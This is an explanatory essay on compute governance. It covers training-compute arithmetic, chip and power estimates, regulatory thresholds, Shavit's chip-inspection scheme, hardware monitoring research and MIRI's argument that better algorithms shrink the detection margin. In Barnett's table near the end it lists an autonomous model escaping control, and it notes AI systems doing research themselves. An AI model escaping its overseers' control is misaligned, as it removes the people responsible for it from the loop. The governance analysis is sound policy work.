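# Whether AI's need for huge training runs makes dangerous AI visible and governable

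## Training runs, computing power and learning efficiency

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from a learning process that a developer runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips are scarce and expensive, and thousands of them need their own building and power supply. Some researchers and officials therefore hope that, if a dangerous AI system can come only from a very large computing job, governments can look for such jobs and perhaps stop them. Policies built on this idea are called compute governance. They monitor or control AI development through chips, clusters of chips and the amount of computing that goes into a model. Whether the idea holds depends on a few technical quantities that are easy to confuse, and on how fast they are changing.

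### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very long mathematical formula. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The formula's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless.

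A model learns from training data, which is mostly text and code, some of it produced by other models. Software feeds the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. A training run is the whole process from start to finish. It produces a file of parameters, and anyone with that file and enough chips to run it can use the model.

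Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Our World in Data defines a floating-point operation as a single arithmetic calculation, such as an addition. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, recent frontier runs, which train the most capable models of the day, take around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

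A rule of thumb gives the total for a run from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training data. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes two operations. Going back through the parameters to work out the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and for these the rule counts only the active parameters.

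The computation needed for training scales with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both quadruples it. Developers have kept scaling up because larger runs have reliably produced better models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, better chips and longer runs. Costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year.

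### Two kinds of efficiency

People often say that AI learns inefficiently, which may mean that it needs a lot of data or a lot of computation. A learner is more sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of ability with less data, and more compute-efficient if it gets there with fewer arithmetic operations. The two often improve together, since a model that needs fewer tokens usually needs less processing, but one can also improve while the other gets worse.

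In an invented example, a developer with plenty of text trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, going through them once. By the rule above, the run takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A second developer works in a field where only one trillion tokens exist, and finds a recipe that brings a model of the same size to the same ability by going through that text 20 times. This model processes 20 trillion tokens, so the run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second method is ten times as sample-efficient as the first and half as compute-efficient. Developers short of data can make this trade in practice, since repetition, with safeguards against mere memorising, gets more out of scarce text but uses more computing.

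Gains in sample efficiency and compute efficiency have different effects on efforts to monitor AI development through its chips. A method that learns from less data but uses more compute would make a training run easier to spot, but would weaken any attempt to control AI by restricting data. An advance in compute efficiency shrinks the run itself, making it harder to spot. Such advances are usually called algorithmic progress, which includes both better methods and better data that reach the same ability with less training compute. Humans learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. This shows that far greater sample efficiency is possible, though it does not alone settle how much compute an equally sample-efficient machine would need.

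### The stages of training, and what comes after

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The standard measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers then put the model through reinforcement learning. They set it tasks, a program or another model scores its attempts, and the software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model learns in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

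Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without any improvement in pretraining itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house index of general capability, while GPT-4o scored 127. These figures come from Kaplan's article, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The model must generate attempts before they can be scored, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones. A training compute figure that covers only pretraining may therefore leave out a substantial part of the total.

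Running a finished model takes additional computing power, called inference compute. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations, or 10^14 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore uses as much compute as about a trillion replies, or about 1,000 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users as of June 2026. The same chips can train and run models, so a building full of them may be training a new model, serving an old one, or both.

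Ostrovsky reports estimates that final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. The shares are approximate because Epoch AI had to match each company's spending to models that appeared three months later. Even so, a developer working at the frontier from scratch needs several times the computing power of its largest run, though it can divide the remainder into smaller jobs.

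What to include in the count is disputed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that it should cover everything a developer spends on a model, including abandoned branches and the training of any "teacher" model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported cost of less than $6 million, shows how wide the gap can be. Its developer had improved it by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, and the $6 million did not include the cost of making the teacher. The figure was a fair account of one step in the process but a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to repeat all of it.

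### From operations to chips and megawatts

The hardware and power needed for a training run can be estimated from its operation count and the speed of its chips. Nvidia's H100, the common reference chip, can reasonably be assumed to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum at the usual 16-bit precision. It loses the rest waiting for data and for other chips. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts.

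| Training compute | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Rental at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.4 billion |

The assumptions hold up fairly well against the most detailed public estimate of a single run, which is for Grok 4, a model released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. Epoch AI starts from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, roughly doubles it for other hardware and adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion. The result is 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak and about 1.3 on average, since chips in training typically draw three-quarters of their maximum. The assumed 1.4 kilowatts lies between the two. The assumed speed matches less closely. Epoch's estimates for Grok 4, of 246 million chip-hours and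 about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, imply about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. If that is right, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 20,000 chips. Lower-precision arithmetic also reduces the number needed, since moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the maximum speed of chips of the H100's generation. The table is therefore more likely to overstate the number of chips than to understate it, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

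The choice of 100 days is also realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. In principle a developer could use fewer chips and wait longer, but the 290 chips that finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would need 27 years for 10^26. Long before that, the developer would do better to start again with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to estimate the longest run worth undertaking.

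Forty megawatts would supply about 40,000 American homes. The 290 chips needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit into a few dozen servers in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch's November 2026 estimate. If the whole site worked on one job at the speed assumed here, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A run that would take up all of a small site's capacity could use 2 percent of a large site's.

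### How large the largest runs are

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so nearly every figure is an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that both figures rely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague."

Estimates for the models of late 2026 differ more widely. David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in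 *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this statement covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. McCandlish's statement is better evidence than Sacks's because it comes from the developer and concerns its own models, but it doesn't cover other companies or every Claude model. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used larger runs. He offered 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a guess for one of them.

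Both figures are below the historical trend. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run at around 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, five times what Sacks suggested and more than 50 times what McCandlish described. Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, and someone may have done a larger run without announcing it. But the Anthropic figures mean that a model can be among the best in the world without coming from one of the largest training runs. This matters to lawmakers because California and New York attach legal duties to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union sets a threshold at 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Kaplan nonetheless considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it.

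Only a small number of organisations, most of them well known, can carry out a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips, but a great many can carry out one that needs a few hundred. How much safety AI's need for computing power provides, if any, and for how long, depends on how many chips it takes to train a model with dangerous abilities and how quickly that number is falling.

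## The view that large training runs make dangerous AI visible and governable

Supporters of compute governance start from the physical bulk of a frontier training run. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system with dangerous abilities can come only from a very large training run.
2. A run of that size needs thousands of specialised chips working together in one place.
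3. Outsiders can find the sites, count the chips and keep chips away from particular buyers.
4. Governments will use these powers, so they will learn of a dangerous run beforehand and can set conditions on it.

The view assumes that dangerous abilities require a large training run and that a large run requires many chips in one place. These are empirical claims, and whether they hold can change as methods improve. Finding data centres and counting their chips are partly engineering problems, since a satellite can photograph a data centre without its owner's consent. But counting the chips inside usually requires a right of entry, and withholding chips requires export laws that several countries keep enforcing. Whether governments would act on what they learned is purely political. Laws and agreements can make the political premises true, but they cannot make dangerous abilities require large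 runs.

The argument focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. Running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, so once someone has published or stolen the parameters, inspectors are unlikely to find every copy. Some harms also do not depend on wide use, since helping to design a new pathogen even once could be enough.

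The main evidence that ability depends on the size of a training run is that larger runs have produced better models. Prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. This is good evidence that more compute produces more capable models, but the argument holds only if nobody can get the same ability with much less compute. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that small, specialised models can have dangerous uses and that better algorithms steadily lower the compute required.

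### Four properties of computing power

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute "high" on all four counts and no other input "high" on any. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements, but there is a physical or economic mechanism behind each.

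Compute is detectable because large clusters take up space and draw tens of megawatts. A large data centre can cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a power allocation, which leave records before any training starts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more in 2023. A few could be underground or inside other industrial plants. The larger difficulty is that finding a data centre does not show whether anyone is training a model there. To learn what the chips are doing, a government needs reports from the owner or instruments on the site.

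A good is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Chips are excludable because their holder can refuse a customer or, as a last resort, unplug the machine. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. Published data and algorithms are harder to withhold because they can be copied at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A ban on chip sales still has a gap, because it does not stop a foreign company from renting chips in a third country. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls this a loophole, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

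Compute can be measured because chips have known speeds, so the number of chips and the hours they run set an upper limit on the size of a training run. A research team's talent has no comparable unit. In practice, governments rely on developers' own figures for the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check on reported training compute. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but the company designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

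The AI chip supply chain is concentrated at three successive steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those chips. Using figures from 2020 to 2023, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent and Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) at over 90 percent. Nvidia's figure excludes Google's own TPUs, which are a different kind of chip. New suppliers cannot enter quickly, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. With so few suppliers, a handful of governments can count chips at the source and decide who may buy them. Ansari warns that this may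 remain possible for no longer than engineers need to develop the stronger controls.

### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that governments should use the size of a training run only to decide which models get a closer look. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. These relationships are imprecise, because ability can jump while error falls gradually, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

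They still prefer a compute threshold as a starting point, mainly because a developer can estimate the compute for a run before there is a model to test. The figure is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help check it without seeing the customer's code or data. Because large runs are expensive, the threshold doesn't affect most small companies and universities. It is also hard to avoid by training less, because with a given method, less compute produces a less capable model.

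Heim and Koessler hold that, as a general rule, a crude measure should trigger only mild duties. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with ecological risk assessment in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and investigates further only if it does. They would allow some precautions from the start if the regulator can lift them later.

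This kind of filter can tolerate false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the line is more serious, because nothing prompts anyone to examine it. The filter therefore works only if the first premise of the optimistic argument is roughly true, even though the filter does not treat compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms will weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

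They recommended counting only pretraining compute because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. This reason is now weaker, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the compute spent on running a model have both grown in relative importance. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing legal regimes and finds that they all base their thresholds on training compute and none covers the running of models. Researchers also disagree about whether to use compute thresholds at all. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed thresholds, some oppose them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures.

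### How inspectors could check a training run

If a developer has reason to under-report, a threshold needs a method of verification. Shavit (2023) proposes one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The design draws on nuclear arms control. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to find out how their owner used them. AI chips pose the same problem, since a harmless run and a forbidden one may differ only in code and data. Shavit assumes an opponent, possibly a government with skilled hackers, that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

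In the first step of the design, software built into the chip briefly freezes it at random moments and copies the model parameters in its memory to the owner's storage. The timing must be random because otherwise the owner could swap in fake parameters just before each copy. The software also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that only those exact parameters would produce, and stores it where the owner cannot alter it. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot captures only a fragment, but that is enough because any other training history would be extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers.

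The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the model from various points. Inspectors at first receive only hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to that transcript without revealing trade secrets.

Inspectors then physically examine a random sample of chips, checking serial numbers, looking for signs of tampering and collecting the stored fingerprints. The developer must account for each fingerprint with a transcript. The two sides load the real transcript onto a neutral cluster with no outside connection, where software repeats selected stretches of the training. If the developer has been honest, each stretch should end very close to the next saved copy of the model, though hardware noise prevents an exact match. With an authentic transcript, inspectors can work out how much compute the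 run used, check what data went into it and test the resulting model.

All of this would be useless if the developer had a secret second stock of chips. Shavit therefore wants an international group of governments to count chips as they leave the factory, track them through packaging and sale, and keep a directory of owners. Random inspections would also help check the directory, since an owner who had secretly resold a chip could not produce it.

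Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Suppose that a share *q* of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and that each of those chips has a probability *w* of holding a snapshot from it. One random inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *qw*, and *s* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *qw*)^*s*. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors therefore need

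*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *qw*)

With one snapshot every ten days on average and a run of 30 days, *w* is about 0.95. If the run used half the owner's chips, four inspections give a 90 percent chance of catching it. If it used 1 percent of them, inspectors need about 240. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming that every chip works at an H100's full theoretical speed:

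| Size of run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 770 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The workload grows in proportion to the computing power under inspection. For a site with the capacity of Colossus 2, equal to 1.5 million H100s, the same formula gives about 900 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could do the job. Shavit also estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The workload also grows as dangerous runs get smaller. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth,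 catching such a run takes about ten times as many inspections.

The design would detect most violations after the fact. Its guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors could step in earlier by looking for runs at a fraction of the limit, but this would require many more inspections.

Shavit acknowledges several gaps. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them, so these untracked chips limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect. Some owners use the same chips for climate models and other non-AI work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell the difference. Researchers had already fooled early versions of the method for checking transcripts. One proposed defence requires the developer to commit to its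 data before training. This does not work easily for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training, and that limitation matters more now than it did in 2023.

### What engineers have built since

The record-keeping that Shavit's design depends on is still being researched. In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Physical inspections need no new technology, and a chip registry needs engineering work but no scientific advance. Methods for proving what training took place have no working prototype. Tamper-resistant counters on the chip are also at the research stage, and Ansari cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips.

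Location tracking is further along. A chip can exchange coded messages with servers at known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from each server. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the company made tracking software compulsory for newer cloud providers outside the United States on 30 November 2026. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small number compared with the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

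Congress may require more. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, while Shavit's arithmetic works only if the owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will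 choose. A location signal also shows only which country a chip is in, not what it is computing.

Several research groups are working on that second problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running models or training them. Software that had learned only from examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. An operator can defeat the method by secretly training a model while the monitor is recording those examples. The monitor then learns to treat training as normal and gives no warning. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that uses data from the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All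 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way for an operator to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It does not cover undeclared chips, for which inspectors would still need something like Shavit's directory.

### Reporting large runs or prohibiting them

People who agree that governments can see large training runs support different policies. The weaker policy imposes duties such as reporting and testing on runs above a certain size. Heim and Koessler take this position, and the compute thresholds now in law broadly follow it. The stronger policy prohibits runs above a certain size. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would stop work automatically after a fixed number of operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted an international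 agreement that would also prohibit large runs. Licensing falls between the two, because a developer could go ahead once it had met the regulator's conditions. Shavit's inspections could support any of these policies. Sastry and colleagues list both reporting rules and hardware limits on cluster size as options, but disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

The weak form can work with much weaker versions of the four premises. Companies need only mostly obey the law and report their own figures, and even an imperfect threshold gives regulators some information. A prohibition has to stop people who want to break it, in every country with enough chips. It also depends heavily on where the limit is set, because a limit that is too high permits the dangerous runs it was meant to prevent, and one that is too low outlaws useful, harmless models. A ban based on compute alone is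 hard to justify under Heim and Koessler's rule that crude measures should carry mild duties.

Advocates of prohibition answer that a filter helps only if the closer evaluation that follows can be trusted. If evaluators cannot reliably tell whether a finished model is dangerous, or if the model could do harm or leak before they finish, then the size of the planned run may be the best information available while the run can still be stopped. The case for the strong form therefore rests as much on distrust of safety testing as on confidence in compute. The strong form also needs controls that work without the owner's cooperation, and the automatic limits in Ramiah and colleagues' proposal rely on tamper-resistant counters that no chipmaker has yet built.

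## The view that better learning will use up the safety margin

Compute governance relies on a safety margin, the gap between the compute a dangerous model needs and the smallest training run that watchers can reliably detect. While this margin is wide, a government can expect to notice a dangerous run. Algorithmic progress narrows the margin every year. Unless detection improves as fast, the margin will eventually close, and someone could then train a dangerous model undetected.

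Supporters of compute governance such as Sastry and colleagues accept this, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more pessimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year, which means the clusters inspectors have to monitor shrink at the same rate. At that pace, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that if the trend continues, consumer computers will eventually be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

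### How long the margin lasts

Suppose that a dangerous ability now needs a training run of *C* operations, that watchers can detect any run of *D* operations or more, and that better methods divide the compute needed by *g* each year. After *t* years the ability needs *C*/*g*^*t* operations. The margin closes when this figure equals *D*, which happens after

*t* = log(*C*/*D*) / log *g*

If *C* is 10^26 FLOP and *D* is 10^24, the margin is a factor of 100. It lasts 4.2 years if *g* is 3, two years if *g* is 10, and 1.1 years if *g* is 60. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60, so experts' disagreement about *g* alone changes how long the margin lasts from about one year to about four.

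| Assumptions | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger at 10^26 FLOP, detection from 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| The same, with chips 1.37 times cheaper each year | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Danger at 10^25 FLOP, detection from 10^24 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| Danger at 10^27 FLOP, detection from 10^24 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
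| Danger at 10^26 FLOP, detection from 5.5 × 10^22 | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

Cheaper chips shorten the time because the same money buys more operations each year, and watchers notice buildings, power use and large purchases rather than the operations themselves. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.37 each year. If watchers can detect only runs above a certain cost, *D* rises by the same factor, and the divisor in the formula becomes log(1.37*g*). This effect is modest compared with that of better methods.

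Nobody knows the true value of *C*, as Scher and colleagues say, and the limits proposed for international agreements vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to prohibit runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. These limits are policy choices with different allowances for caution, not measurements of danger. Still, a thousandfold disagreement about *C* is equivalent to 6.3 years of progress even at the slowest rate, and there is no margin left if *C* is already below *D*.

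Governments could also lower *D*. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval from 10^22, and allowing no more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them could perform about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days. The last row of the table shows that such a strict rule, if perfectly enforced, would add 2.6 years to the margin at *g* = 3, but only about eight months at *g* = 60.

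The formula assumes steady progress, but real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at *g* = 3, and a jump of that size could come with little warning. A limit on training might also slow research and so reduce *g*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many past innovations would have stayed within various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A government that successfully prohibited large runs would therefore still have to expect its margin to shrink.

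### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to thresholds for different reasons than MIRI's researchers, who want a limit that stays effective. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she doubts that any fixed number can identify risky models and worries that thresholds draw attention away from the harms of models already in use.

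One argument for this view is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to performance. Developers can get more from the same compute by cleaning their data, by training a model further on instructions or on a stronger model's outputs, or by giving it tools and documents to consult. Hooker points out that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons show that model size is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence that the safety margin is shrinking, because training compute also depends on how much text a model learns from.

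Hooker also argues that nobody can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws are much less reliable for specific abilities than for prediction error, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability improves smoothly with compute, but other skills improve erratically. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing any riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. The general thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 came with no published justification either. They also don't account for what happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing at that stage could make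 a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. The European Union similarly defines people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of the median. A relative threshold would keep regulators' workload manageable, which a fixed one does not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

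But a relative threshold rises as models improve, while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls. A model that could help make a weapon might rank in the top tenth one year and be unremarkable three years later, though no safer. Regulators who use compute thresholds therefore have reason to raise them, to limit the number of models they must examine, and reason to lower them, to keep catching the same ability. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for the efficiency of the training method. In principle, this would correct for the falling compute requirement, but regulators would need to know about methods that leading developers now keep secret.

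*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) answers Hooker much as Heim and Koessler would, by defending thresholds that trigger only mild duties such as registering a model. It adds that governments may have no better measure until they can evaluate models well themselves. This defense does not help a government that wants to use the same threshold to stop a dangerous model from being built.

### Why Barnett thinks the loss would be permanent

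Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to. The plan under examination is the one that Scher and colleagues drafted, which Barnett co-wrote. Its limit on training works only under two conditions:

1. Training an advanced model requires a large cluster, which governments are monitoring.
2. Any model that a developer can train with less compute than the limit is not dangerous.

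Algorithmic progress undermines limits on training compute and the monitoring that enforces them. If a dangerous run comes to need less compute than the limit allows, governments have to lower the limit. If it comes to fit on a cluster too small for them to monitor, lowering the limit no longer helps, because nobody is checking whether the run complies. Training spread across many small clusters also escapes monitoring, even if the total compute stays large. Running a finished model for longer could make it dangerous even if its training stayed under the limit.

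Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training advances; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
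| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms or longer running times raise ability; someone creates or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; an autonomous model escapes control |

Barnett does not explicitly say why algorithmic progress belongs in the last row, but one plausible reason is that no inspector can confirm that a laboratory has forgotten a better training method. Losing control of chips is easier to undo. If operators learned to defeat the monitoring on their chips, governments could, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states check that they were unpowered. This would restore control, though Barnett notes that it would sacrifice the economic benefits of running existing models. However, Barnett also thinks that a very wide spread of chips might be irreversible in practice.

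If governments cannot undo the discovery of better learning methods, they can preserve the safety margin for long only by preventing further discoveries. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Barnett believes any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, but concedes that these would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

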